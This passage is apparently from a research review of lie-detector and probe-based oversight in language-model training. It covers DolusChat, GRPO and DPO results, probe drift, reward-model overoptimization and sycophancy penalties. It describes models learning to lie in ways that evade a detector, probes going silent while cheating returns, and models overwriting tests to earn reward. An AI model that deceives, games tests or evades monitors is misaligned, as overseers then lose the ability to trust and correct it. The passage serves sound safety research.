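Their dataset, DolusChat, contains 65,000 examples written by other AI models. Each gives an assistant some facts and a user's question, followed by a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a log shows that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it. Because every lie contradicts the facts in the prompt, a monitor that reads only the text could also catch it. The experiment therefore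 doesn't cover lies about a model's own knowledge or intentions, for which internal signals would be most valuable.

The detector is a linear probe that reads the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of each answer. The researchers used 5% of the examples to build it, 5% to test the final models and the other 90% for preference learning. The probe had an AUROC of 0.993. The researchers could set its threshold to catch anywhere from 35% to 99.8% of lies, but catching more than 99% meant wrongly flagging over 10% of honest answers.

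A formula stood in for the labellers. An undetected lie is worth 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1, and the probability that a labeller prefers the lie is

e^(lie's points) / (e^(lie's points) + e^(truth's points))

For an undetected lie, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. For a detected lie it is 0.37 / (0.37 + 2.72), or about 12%. The paper's text gives 5% for the second figure, but FAR's own summary, *Avoiding AI Deception*, agrees with the formula, since its labellers prefer the truth to a detected lie 88% of the time. (The formula gives about 5% for a detected lie against an undetected one, which may be where the slip came from.)

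Real labellers would be less predictable, and they would judge whether an answer was useful, which DolusChat doesn't measure. Every comparison in the experiment pairs a lie with a truthful answer, whereas real preference data would include many pairs in which both answers are honest.

### How many lies the detector has to catch

If the detector catches a share t of lies, a lie earns on average

−1 × t + 2 × (1 − t) = 2 − 3t

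A truthful answer always gets a reward of 1, so lying gets a higher average reward only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. If a model couldn't learn which lies go undetected, a detector that caught half of them would be enough to favor honesty.

In practice the detector had to be much better than that. Cundy and Gleave trained some models with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several responses to the same prompt. These models lied in more than 85% of their answers when the detector caught fewer than about 75% of lies, though the paper gives various values for this threshold between 60% and 75%. With a detector that catches 70%, lies in the dataset earn −0.1 on average, so the models must have learned to tell the kinds of lies that it misses. Their lies almost always passed the detector that the researchers had used in labelling.

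A more sensitive detector instead made the model more honest, even though the labellers still preferred any lie that went undetected. When the detector caught 95% of lies, only 8% of the trained model's answers were lies, compared with 22% for the original Llama model.

Sensitivity matters so much partly because the model never trained on the detector's score. GRPO used rewards from a separate reward model, which had learned to imitate the labellers' choices. To reward undetected lies, the reward model had to learn to recognise them. Of the 58,500 lies in the preference data, a detector that catches 70% leaves about 17,550 undetected lies to learn from, while one that catches 99% leaves only 585.

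Cundy and Gleave also trained a stronger reward model on the exact points instead of the labellers' noisy choices. When the detector caught 88% of lies, this reward model recognized about 35% of the undetected ones, and the final policy lied in about 25% of its answers. When the detector caught 70%, the reward model recognized about 55%, and the policy lied in about 90%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the moderate rise in recognition fully explains the jump in lying. The stronger reward model also produced deceptive policies at higher detector sensitivities than the ordinary one did. More capable reward models may therefore need more sensitive detectors, because they can learn a detector's errors from fewer examples.

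This failure occurred even though the detector read the activations of the frozen original model and affected training only indirectly, through a reward that imitated its verdicts. This setup therefore does not guarantee honesty.

The detector remained partly useful, however. With a detector that caught 57% of lies, 93% of the trained model's answers were lies, and nearly all of them scored below the detector's threshold. But many still scored well above honest answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them, though with more false alarms. The labels depended only on whether a lie crossed the threshold, so training put little pressure on the scores to fall further.

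### Sampling and fixed pairs

Models trained with DPO were much more honest than those trained with GRPO. They lied in less than 25% of answers at realistic detector sensitivities, and never in more than 65%, even when the detector caught only about a third of lies. Their lying increased gradually as the detector became less sensitive, rather than jumping suddenly as it did with GRPO.

GRPO is an on-policy method, so the model trains on responses it has just written. Cundy and Gleave sampled eight per prompt. If seven are honest and get a reward of 1, and the eighth is an undetected lie that gets 2, the average is 1.125. Before rescaling, the update therefore weights the lie by +0.875 and each honest answer by −0.125. Because all eight responses answer the same question, the comparison isolates what was different about the lie. The next batch then contains more lies of that kind, including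 slight variations, and training reinforces the variations that get the highest reward. This can happen even if the first lie escaped detection by accident.

DPO, as Cundy and Gleave used it, had only two ready-made answers to each question. If one lie escaped the detector and another did not, they usually also differed in topic, question and facts, so training could not easily tell what had made the difference. It also never tried a new lie to see whether the detector would miss it. DPO could still learn how often the labellers preferred lies overall, which is

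0.73 × (1 − t) + 0.12 × t

The table compares this share with the results for three models, each of which answered 100 test prompts.

| Method | Lies the detector caught | Average points for a lie | Pairs in which labellers preferred the lie | Trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 23% | 15% |
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 15% | 8% |

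In the first row, the labellers preferred the truth in most pairs, but the model still learned to lie nearly all the time. Cundy and Gleave observe that DPO models stay much closer to the labellers' overall preference, which suggests these models mostly fail to learn to fool the detector.

The drawback of DPO is that on-policy methods usually produce better models, because they can find good answers that aren't in the dataset. As with best-of-n selection, DPO's advantage might also shrink if a developer repeatedly collected new answers from the latest model, labelled them with the same detector and ran DPO again.

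### The KL penalty

In *Avoiding AI Deception*, Cundy and Gleave also varied β, the strength of the KL penalty. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, raising β from 0 to 0.5 reduced lying under GRPO from as much as 95% of answers to as little as 25%. Raising β made much less difference with a detector that caught 91% of lies and already kept the model mostly honest. At very low values of β, the lies became repetitive and formulaic.

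The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows why β can matter so much. An undetected lie earns one point more than the truth, so the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of such a lie by e^(1/β), which is about 7.4 for β = 0.5 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1, the researchers' usual setting. If, for example, the reference model tells an undetected lie in 5% of its answers and the truth in the rest, the best policy lies 28% of the time with β = 0.5 and about 99.9% of the time with β = 0.1. Training usually stops before it reaches the best policy, but the calculation suggests that GRPO's results changed so suddenly because, under a weak penalty, even a modest reward for a recognizable kind of lie is enough to make that lie dominate.

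The penalty for diverging from the reference model protects honesty only if that model is honest. Cundy and Gleave are unsure whether frontier developers could use a penalty strong enough to do this, since those developers train reasoning models with increasingly weak penalties.

### Larger models

It was hard to predict how the method would work on larger models. Their activations separate lies from honest answers more clearly, which helps the detector, but larger reward models may also be better at learning the detector's errors. In a follow-up, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, including Cundy and Gleave, tested Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion, using an on-policy method similar to GRPO. They adjusted β throughout training to keep the KL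 divergence near 0.15, because the same β lets some models move further than others.

The researchers' main measure was undetected deception, the share of all answers that are lies and pass the detector. With a detector that caught 99% of lies in the training data, undetected deception fell from 34% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% for the 405-billion-parameter one. The downward trend was statistically robust for Llama when the detector caught at least 80% of lies, even without the largest model, which they trained only once at each setting. Qwen models showed a similar but noisier trend when the detector caught a high share of lies, and no significant trend when it caught 70% or less.

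Better detection is probably not the main reason for the improvement. When the detector caught 80% of lies or fewer, larger reward models were more likely to rank undetected lies above honest answers, which should have made the final models less honest. But the larger models were also more honest before this training. The smallest models initially gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time and the largest less than 20%. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that lying in the reference model and the reward model's preference for undetected lies predicted undetected deception in the final model about equally well.

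For the largest model, 14% undetected deception after training is only a modest improvement on less than 20% total deception before it. The result is still encouraging, because the labellers rewarded every lie that the detector missed. The method seems to have preserved the model's existing honesty, which is often what a developer needs.

The follow-up also suggests that the original study undercounted lies. In both studies, GPT-4o judged whether the trained models' answers were deceptive, but Hollinsworth and colleagues gave it stricter instructions. On 200 answers from a model trained with a detector that caught 70% of lies, GPT-4o labelled 57.5% deceptive under the old instructions and 74.0% under the new ones. The two sets of labels differed on 33 answers, and a person who checked these without seeing the labels agreed with the new set on 28. For the model before training, the gap was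 only 6.5 percentage points. Training had apparently made the lies subtler and harder for both the judge and the detector to recognize.

### Honest answers wrongly flagged

In these experiments, the detector was usually trained on the same kind of conversation it later labelled. A developer may lack labelled lies for a new task and have to use a detector trained on other data. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this with one detector trained on MASK, a set of 1,000 examples in which the prompt pressures the model to lie, and another trained on TrueFalseFacts, a set of 612 simple true and false statements. Both detectors produced models about as honest as the DolusChat detector did, but they wrongly flagged far more honest answers as lies.

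The false positive rates come from Hollinsworth and colleagues' online summary of the study and are for detectors that catch 90% of the lies in DolusChat. The last column shows what these rates would cost a developer who had 120,000 answers, 12,000 of them lies, and sent every flagged answer to an expensive labeller.

| Model family | Detector's training data | Honest answers wrongly flagged | Answers to check |
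|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | DolusChat | 0.3% | 11,100 |
| Llama | MASK | 3.7% | 14,800 |
| Llama | TrueFalseFacts | 14% | 25,900 |
| Qwen | DolusChat | 1.9% | 12,900 |
| Qwen | MASK | 43% to 67% | 57,200 to 83,200 |

A developer could instead have experts check answers at random. If they check a share q of all answers, the average reward for a lie is 2 − 3q, so checking just over a third of the answers, or about 40,000, makes the reward for honesty higher. The transferred Llama detectors need fewer checks than that, but the Qwen ones need more. Random checks also have no pattern for a model to learn. For Qwen, a developer using the MASK detectors would therefore need more expert checks for a method that a model can learn to evade.

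These rates also assume that the developer can set the threshold to catch 90% of lies on the new task, which requires labelled lies from that task. Without them, the developer might unknowingly use a detector that catches only 60% or 70% of lies, which is in the range where Cundy and Gleave's GRPO models learned to lie.

Changing who wrote the answers can reduce a detector's accuracy as much as changing the subject. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a detector on DolusChat's ready-made answers, then applied it to answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At high sensitivities, it flagged more than half of the model's honest answers as lies. A detector trained on the model's own answers avoided most of this problem.

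Developers can avoid checking flagged answers by automatically rejecting them all. A wrongly flagged honest answer then gets −1, the same as a detected lie. Cundy and Gleave found signs that this made models lie more when the detector caught over 90% of lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not see this effect, even with a transferred detector that wrongly flagged about half of the honest answers. They suggest that the most clearly honest answers may still have received higher rewards than borderline ones, but they did not test this explanation. Until someone does, relying on automatic rejection with so many false alarms would be risky.

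### Lies that nobody asked for

The detectors had a more serious weakness with uninstructed lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues usually collected lies from the Llama models by instructing them to deceive, but the models sometimes lied without the instruction. The detectors separated the instructed lies from honest answers almost perfectly, but they flagged only 9% of the uninstructed lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model. The overall AUROCs were still high, at 0.94 and 0.98, because fewer than one in ten of the test lies were uninstructed.

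If a detector catches only 9% of lies, the average lie earns 1.73 points under the labelling rule, far more than the truth. A developer who measured sensitivity on instructed lies could therefore believe that a detector was safe when training with it would reward most of the lies the model actually tells. Hollinsworth and colleagues don't consider the low detection rate strong evidence that the detector is broken, because many of the missed lies are subtle and some disclose nearly as much as the honest answer. But cheap labellers are also most likely to miss subtle lies.

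Other studies have found similar gaps. One of the probes that did badly in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* was trained on DolusChat. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes Liars' Bench, which contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. On a part built from questions about hazardous knowledge, two probes failed to detect the lies. One was trained on honest and deceptive instructions, and the other relies on asking the model whether it has just been deceptive. Only a probe trained on Liars' Bench itself detected them.

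Detector accuracy also varies between models. Cooney applied the same kind of probe to 12 models and measured its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of lies and honest answers it classified correctly. This ranged from 68% for Qwen3-4B to 93% for Qwen3.5-27B. Accuracy did not always rise with model size, since the probe reached 80% on Qwen3-14B but 76% on Qwen3-32B. A developer would therefore have to measure a detector's sensitivity on each new model.

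Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend investing in varied training data for the detector before using the method on larger models. The dataset in *Telling FIBS* provides some of this variety. Its 163,016 transcripts include lies from deception games as well as lies that models were instructed to tell. But only 5.5% of the transcripts contain written reasoning, so the dataset provides little training data for detecting lies in the long reasoning that many current models produce. Neither FAR study tested reasoning models.

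## What training does to the meaning of a concept direction

Cundy and Gleave's lie detector read a frozen model, so training could not change the activations behind its scores. A developer who wants to monitor the trained model itself has to apply an old probe to new activations. If the probe starts missing lies, there are at least three possible reasons:

- The concept has moved. The model still separates honest answers from lies, but along a different direction from the one the probe reads.
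- The scores have shifted. The probe still ranks lies above honest answers, but all its scores have fallen, so the old alarm threshold is too high.
- The model's judgement has changed. It now classifies some conduct differently, for instance treating a shortcut as honest, and the probe correctly reads the new classification.

Suppose honest answers score −2 on average and lies score 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group and a threshold of 0.

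| | Average score of honest answers | Average score of lies | Lies above the threshold | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2 | 2 | 98% | 0.998 |
| All scores fall by 3 | −5 | −1 | 16% | 0.998 |
| The concept moves, so the gap along the probe shrinks | −0.5 | 0.5 | 69% | 0.76 |
| The model comes to treat half of the lies as honest | −2 | 0 | 50% | 0.75 |

To find out which change has happened, a developer can start by running one fixed set of labelled transcripts through both models. Because the text is the same, any change in the scores must come from the activations. If the AUROC holds steady, the scores have only shifted, and recalibration (choosing a new threshold) solves the problem. If the AUROC falls, the developer can train a new probe on the new activations. A high AUROC for the new probe means that something in the activations still separates the transcripts.

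Training can move the direction that represents honesty, or it can change whether the model classifies shortcuts as honest. Both changes can give almost the same AUROC, as the table shows. The developer can distinguish them by asking the trained model whether the shortcuts are honest and by testing the old probe on unrelated lies. The probe should do worse on lies of every kind if the direction has moved, but it should still detect the unrelated lies if only the classification of shortcuts has changed.

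### How far directions move

Updating a model can make probes less reliable even when nobody trains against them. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four properties on two open models, then applied them to updated versions. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced the AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, and left about one probe in seven with an AUROC below 0.70. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, and those that separated harmful requests from harmless ones that sound harmful were the most stable.

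Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found much smaller losses. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model. The direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC never fell by more than 0.015 on either of two sets of test prompts, and sometimes rose. Both studies used the XSTest prompts, and Duan's most stable probes were the XSTest ones, so the difference between the studies may depend largely on what the probes detect.

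A concept direction can rotate without making a probe less accurate, because the probe's score depends only on the component of an activation along the probe's weights. For example, suppose a probe has weights w = (1, 0), and the average activations for harmful and harmless text differ by (2, 0). If training changes this difference to (2, 2.4), it rotates by about 50°, but its component along w is still 2. The old probe works as well as before, provided the scores within each group are no more spread out.

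In the Goodfire study *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained two chat models to be less harmful, using an internal harmfulness score as the reward. They ran the same 1,000 labelled answers through each version. When the score came from a frozen copy, the harmfulness direction in one model rotated by about 50°, but the original probe's AUROC fell only from 0.87 to 0.84.

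When gradients flowed through the original probe, its AUROC fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, while a new linear probe reached 0.84 to 0.86. In a 400-update run, the original probe fell to 0.30, meaning it usually scored harmful answers below safe ones, but new probes still reached at least 0.83. When the researchers used the original probe's score only as a reward, its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86.

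This supports the distinction between direct and indirect pressure, and a further experiment shows that gradients through the original probe themselves degrade it. On one model, a training method left the original probe with an AUROC of 0.82. When Fel and colleagues added a penalty with gradients through the probe, the AUROC fell to 0.67. Each of these harmfulness results comes from a single run, but the researchers saw the same pattern in three runs on a puzzle where a model could cheat by opening a forbidden file. There, the original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 with gradients and to between 0.87 and 0.90 without them. New probes reached 0.97 or more in both cases.

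### Probes that fall silent

Balanced accuracy depends on a threshold, so a shift in the scores may explain part of its fall on the puzzle. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) found a much clearer case in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*. They trained an open 20-billion-parameter model on programming problems whose tests it could cheat, and penalized high scores from a frozen monitor, with gradients flowing through the monitor. They did three training runs with each of four monitors, then passed the same 553 responses, about half of which cheated, through every trained model.

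After 720 training steps, none of the monitors flagged any of the 553 responses at the original threshold. But one monitor, a small network that scores the activations at each token, still separated cheating tokens from the rest with an AUROC of about 0.99. Its scores distinguished cheating almost as well as before, but no longer reached the threshold.

The monitors' silence did not indicate how often the models cheated. Cheating had returned in ten of the twelve runs and stayed rare in the other two, but the monitors were equally silent in all of them. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu instead used a monitor's score only to adjust the reward, the monitor still flagged nearly all the cheating responses at its old threshold, with few false alarms.

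Recalibration is the easiest repair. If the whole distribution of probe scores has shifted, a developer can run known honest transcripts through the new model and set the threshold so that, say, 1% of them trigger an alarm. This requires no new examples of cheating, though some are needed to check that the probe still scores cheating higher than honest behavior. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also suggest recalibrating during training, but have not tested whether it would keep cheating rare.

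### Toxicity probes under two kinds of training

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) compares two ways to train a model on a probe. After each, the researchers measured old, held-out and retrained probes. They used Gemma-3-1B, a one-billion-parameter Google model without alignment training, and asked it to respond to toxic comments from an online discussion dataset. A text classifier labelled each response toxic or not. The researchers used those labels to train linear probes on the average activation across a response, with 500 examples per probe.

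For DPO, the model wrote five responses to each prompt, and the least toxic and most toxic formed a preference pair. The text classifier ranked the responses in one version, a single probe in another, and the average of ten probes in a third. Each probe was trained on different examples, and the average cosine similarity between their weights was only 0.25 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

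The second method was ordinary fine-tuning on 10,000 toxic comments, with the probe's estimated probability of toxicity added to the loss. The added term acts directly on the activations. The method is meant for a developer who wants a model to learn from unfiltered text without becoming more toxic. The ten-probe version used one probe at a time and switched between them during training.

| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC of training probes | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of retrained probes |
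|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs ranked by text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no probe in the loss | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe in the loss | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes in the loss | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

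Before DPO, 23% of responses were toxic, so all three versions helped. The classifier's lead over the probes is only three or four responses out of 100, which could easily be due to chance.

Probes lost less accuracy when the model was trained on a probe's rankings than when it was trained on a text classifier's rankings, the opposite of what Goodhart's law suggests. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning preferences from a probe encourages the model to keep the features that the probe reads, while learning them from a text classifier does not.

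This explanation needs an extra step for DPO, where the probe only selects the preference pairs. Perhaps the two responses in each pair differ in a way the model already represents clearly, so learning to tell them apart strengthens that representation.

The difference may also come from the responses, because Wehner and Fritz collected activations as each model wrote its own responses instead of running one fixed set through all the models. The text classifier both ranked the pairs and supplied the labels, so training on its rankings may have removed the responses it found most clearly toxic. The remaining toxic responses would be closer to the classifier's cut-off and harder for any probe to classify, even if the model's representation of toxicity had not changed.

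The retrained probe's 0.770 probably also understates what the activations contain. The held-out probes, which are also linear, reached 0.866 on the same model, so retraining missed a better linear probe. It may have had too few examples. If the researchers again used 500 responses, only about 55 would have been toxic.

Adding a probe-based penalty to the loss made the probes used in training slightly less accurate, but retraining them restored the lost accuracy. Wehner and Fritz think most of the drop in accuracy occurred because training lowered the probes' scores while keeping their order, so a lower threshold would restore much of it. This was a mild test, because the penalty barely changed the model's behaviour. Toxicity rose from 22% to 35% with the penalty and to 38% without it.

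The experiment used one small model and a single run for each method, and the researchers describe the results as noisy. It is a useful counterexample to the view that training on a probe must ruin the probe, but it doesn't show that DPO generally protects probes.

### When the model judges its conduct differently

*The Obfuscation Atlas*, by Taufeeque and colleagues, found that general deception probes can lose accuracy during ordinary reinforcement learning, with no probe in the reward. One of the researchers later proposed that the model's judgement changes. In this account, as the model is rewarded for cheating and learns to do it more often, it comes to regard cheating as less deceptive, and the probe picks up this change.

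The researcher tested the idea on a small coding model that had learned to override the tests for its own code. On a quiz about whether this is acceptable, the original model gave approving answers to 6 of 20 questions. The count was 10 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 14 after training with a probe penalty. Fine-tuning the original model on examples of cheating, without reinforcement learning, raised the count to between 10 and 12. The probe was worst at detecting cheating in the models that approved of it most.

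The evidence is suggestive, but the quiz is short. If the 20 answers are independent, the rise from 6 to 10 is about 1.3 standard errors and could be chance, while the rise from 6 to 14 is about 2.8. The answers also come from the model being tested, so they may not reflect what its activations represent. Training that makes cheating more likely may also make the model more likely to defend it, and a model with a reason to mislead its developers could call cheating dishonest and cheat anyway.

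If the explanation is right, keeping a probe out of the reward does not fully protect it. The probe's score may correctly show that the model does not represent its conduct as deceptive, but the developer wants to know whether the model is cheating. A probe trained on the conduct itself may stay accurate for longer. Before a model had learned to cheat, Ustaomeroglu and Qu built a monitor from texts that marked exactly where a cheat occurs. After ordinary reinforcement learning had made cheating common, the unchanged monitor still identified the cheating tokens with an AUROC of 0.995. The two results come from different models and methods, so labelling may not be the only reason for the difference.

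Training against harmfulness raises a similar question about whether the model still recognizes harm. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that its trained models rarely refused harmful requests and often interpreted them as harmless ones. One model, when asked how to make a bomb, gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Asking such a model whether the original request was harmful would be a first step towards finding out.

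### What a retrained probe can restore

Retraining the probe works well when the concept has only moved. In 42 of Duan's cases, new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost accuracy. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* updates its probes throughout training, with gradients flowing through them. Models quickly learned to satisfy a fixed probe while remaining harmful, but training against continuously updated probes made them much less harmful. A new probe then reached about the same AUROC as one trained on the original model. But when Fel and colleagues repeated this training, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.64 on one model and 0.52 on the other.

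These updates used the same 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers every time. Old texts keep their labels, so a developer can run them through the new model and fit a new probe without labelling anything. But such a probe may succeed only because the harmful and harmless texts use different words, which any language model has to represent. Tsatsos compared probes with a classifier trained only on the text. The probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher on XSTest, but sometimes only 0.03 higher on other prompts. A retrained probe is evidence about the model's own concept only to the extent that it outperforms such a classifier.

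Duan also tested a repair that uses no labels at all. It runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, then fits a matrix A that maps each new activation back to the corresponding old one. The old probe reads the result:

score = w·(Ah) + b

This repaired all 111 stale probes that needed it, though the standard for repair was fairly lenient: recovering half of the lost AUROC or reaching 0.70. But with a perfect map, Ah would be the original model's activation on the same text, which the developer could get by running a frozen copy. A good map could therefore hide a change in the new model's judgement by translating its activations back into the old model's.

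A new linear probe can also miss information that is still in the activations. Suppose a concept is present when two entries of an activation have the same sign and absent when their signs differ. Each entry averages zero in both cases, and no weighted sum of the entries can separate the two cases, but their product can. Fel and colleagues found an encoding of this general kind in an image model after removing the linear trace of a concept at one layer. A new linear probe at that layer had an AUROC of 0.59, while a non-linear one exceeded 0.98.

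Results from Fel and colleagues give some support to Nanda's worry that repeated retraining could make a concept unreadable. In a small artificial network, they found that removing the concept's direction favoured the non-linear form when the direction was refitted frequently. When it was refitted less often, a new linear probe could read the concept. Their harmfulness experiments were more reassuring, because non-linear probes improved on new linear ones by only 0.02 to 0.04, and the improvement was about as large in models trained without any harmfulness penalty.

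Once the model misbehaves in new ways, old texts are no longer enough, and the developer needs labelled examples of the new behaviour. These become harder to find as training succeeds. If one response in 1,000 is a lie, collecting 250 lies means checking about 250,000 responses. The old probe could narrow the search, but it would mostly find the kinds of lies it can already detect.

Retraining a probe on new labels also does not undo a change in how the model classifies conduct. If a developer labels shortcuts as dishonest and retrains the probe, it may detect shortcuts perfectly even if the model still represents them as honest. That helps catch shortcuts, but the probe has learned the developer's classification and may miss the next kind of conduct that the model comes to represent as honest. People can at least label toxicity or cheating on tests from the text or the code, but to label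 a model's statements about its own intentions, they would first have to know which ones were lies.

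## Whether internal signals withstand optimization better than output-based reward models

Output-based reward models are the natural comparison for probes because they also learn from imperfect labels, and developers have trained language models against them for years. Training on a probe gains a developer something if the probe's score stays accurate for longer than a reward model's under the same optimization pressure. If both fail at about the same point, the developer has weakened the probe as a monitor without gaining a better training signal.

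### How true reward rises and falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how reward models fail as optimization against them increases. Having humans grade every response would have cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton treated the scores from a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used this model to label 90,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against each smaller reward model and checked the results with the 6-billion-parameter model.

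The small model's score kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original, two formulas describe the true reward R:

best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the β term mostly to the extremal Goodhart effect.

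Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β, where the true reward is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β as the height of the peak.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the true reward is βd.

The table works through the best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.2, chosen for illustration.

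| Responses sampled | KL divergence (nats) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 2.13 | 1.22 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1 billion | 19.7 | 4.44 | 0.50 |

A developer who samples a few hundred responses gets nearly all the benefit, and the decline afterwards is slow. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula based on results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning generally moves a model further from its starting point for the same gain. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d ≈ 4.5, or about 20 nats, with a true reward of about 0.9.

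Larger reward models had smaller values of β and higher peaks, and more labels helped too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Larger policies gained less from optimization but did not overoptimize more. The KL penalty did not improve the true reward at a given distance from the original model, so its effect was like stopping training early.

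Later work qualifies the finding about reward model size. In the 2022 experiment, the labels were correct by definition, so all errors came from the small model's imperfect learning. The FAR studies of lie detectors used labels with a systematic gap, and larger reward models often learned that gap better. A larger reward model may therefore make fewer errors of its own but reproduce the labellers' errors more accurately.

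None of the probe studies from Goodfire, FAR or Stanford fits a curve of this kind. In the Countdown run that started from the outcome-trained model, the checker's score follows a similar shape, rising slightly before the collapse. But one run with one probe is too little to estimate how α and β depend on a probe's size or its number of labels.

### How different the two signals are

The reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* were language models with an extra output that turns activations into a single number. A linear probe on a frozen copy of a model has almost the same structure. The main difference is that reward-model training adjusts the whole network, while fitting a probe adjusts only the step that turns activations into a number.

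| | Output-based reward model | Probe on a frozen copy | Probe on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the labels adjust | The whole network | The probe | The probe |
| Can it detect something the policy represents but does not write? | Only if the text gives it away | Only if the original model would represent it on reading the text | Yes |
| Can training the policy change the activations it reads? | No | No | Yes |

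The usual argument for internal signals is that they can reveal information that is missing from the output text. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* argues for monitoring activations on this basis, because the reward hacking it studies is hard to detect from final outputs alone. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model protects it from changes in the policy's activations, but also gives up much of the access to this missing information.

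Larger reward models held up better in the 2022 curves, but this is compatible with Goodfire's argument that a small probe can learn few false rules. Size in that experiment also determined how well a reward model could interpret a response, and a small probe on a large model can use what the large model has already learned. A developer might therefore combine the large model's interpretation of a response with a simple scoring rule.

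Probes are attractive partly because they need few labels, but this is also a weakness. A few hundred examples may be enough to train an accurate probe, but they are much less likely to be enough for it to distinguish the concept from everything that usually accompanies it.

### A sycophancy probe inside a reward model

An early attempt to combine the two kinds of signal ran into this problem. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, wanted to correct reward models that favour flattery. They trained a probe on the reward model's own activations to recognize sycophantic responses, and subtracted its score S from the ordinary reward R:

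new reward = R − λS

They chose λ so that, among responses to the same prompt, the standard deviation of the probe penalty was about three quarters that of the reward. If the two vary independently, the penalty accounts for 0.75² / (1 + 0.75²), or 36%, of the variance in the new reward.

The probe learned from 398 examples. When the researchers used only opinion questions, it learned to treat any agreement with the user as sycophantic, even agreement that the earth is round. They then added questions with right answers and labelled agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong. They found this confound because they were looking for it, and searching over many responses might have revealed others.

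To test the method, the researchers had a language model comment on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. A sycophantic model praises the poems the user likes and criticizes the others. When the researchers used UltraRM, an open reward model, to choose the best of up to 32 responses, the gap in favorability between comments on liked and disliked poems grew with the number of responses. With the probe's penalty, the gap shrank. Selecting with a second reward model, Starling-RM, reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, and adding the penalty reduced it further.

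Papadatos and Freedman's experiment is the closest thing to an overoptimization curve for a probe, because it measures sycophancy itself as selection gets stronger. But choosing the best of 32 responses moves only about 2.5 nats from the original model, and in the illustrative table above, true reward is still rising at that distance. They also didn't compare the probe with a judge that reads the text for sycophancy, so the experiment shows that a targeted penalty helps, but not that the penalty had to be internal.

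### A probe and a judge against the same cheating

*Steering RL Training* (December 2025), by Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda, does make that comparison. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on much the same task as Wu and Tang used. The model earned 3 points for passing tests, which it could overwrite, and 0.5 for correctly formatted code. Before training, it tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of its responses. After 200 training steps, it cheated in 79% of its responses.

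The researchers tried two ways of using a monitor to prevent this. The penalty subtracted 3 points from every response the monitor flagged, and screening left flagged responses out of the update. The monitors were a linear probe, a judge (Claude Haiku 4.5, which read the responses) and a program with access to the ground truth. The researchers also randomly corrupted the program's verdicts to lower its accuracy to 90% or 70%. They ran each combination three times.

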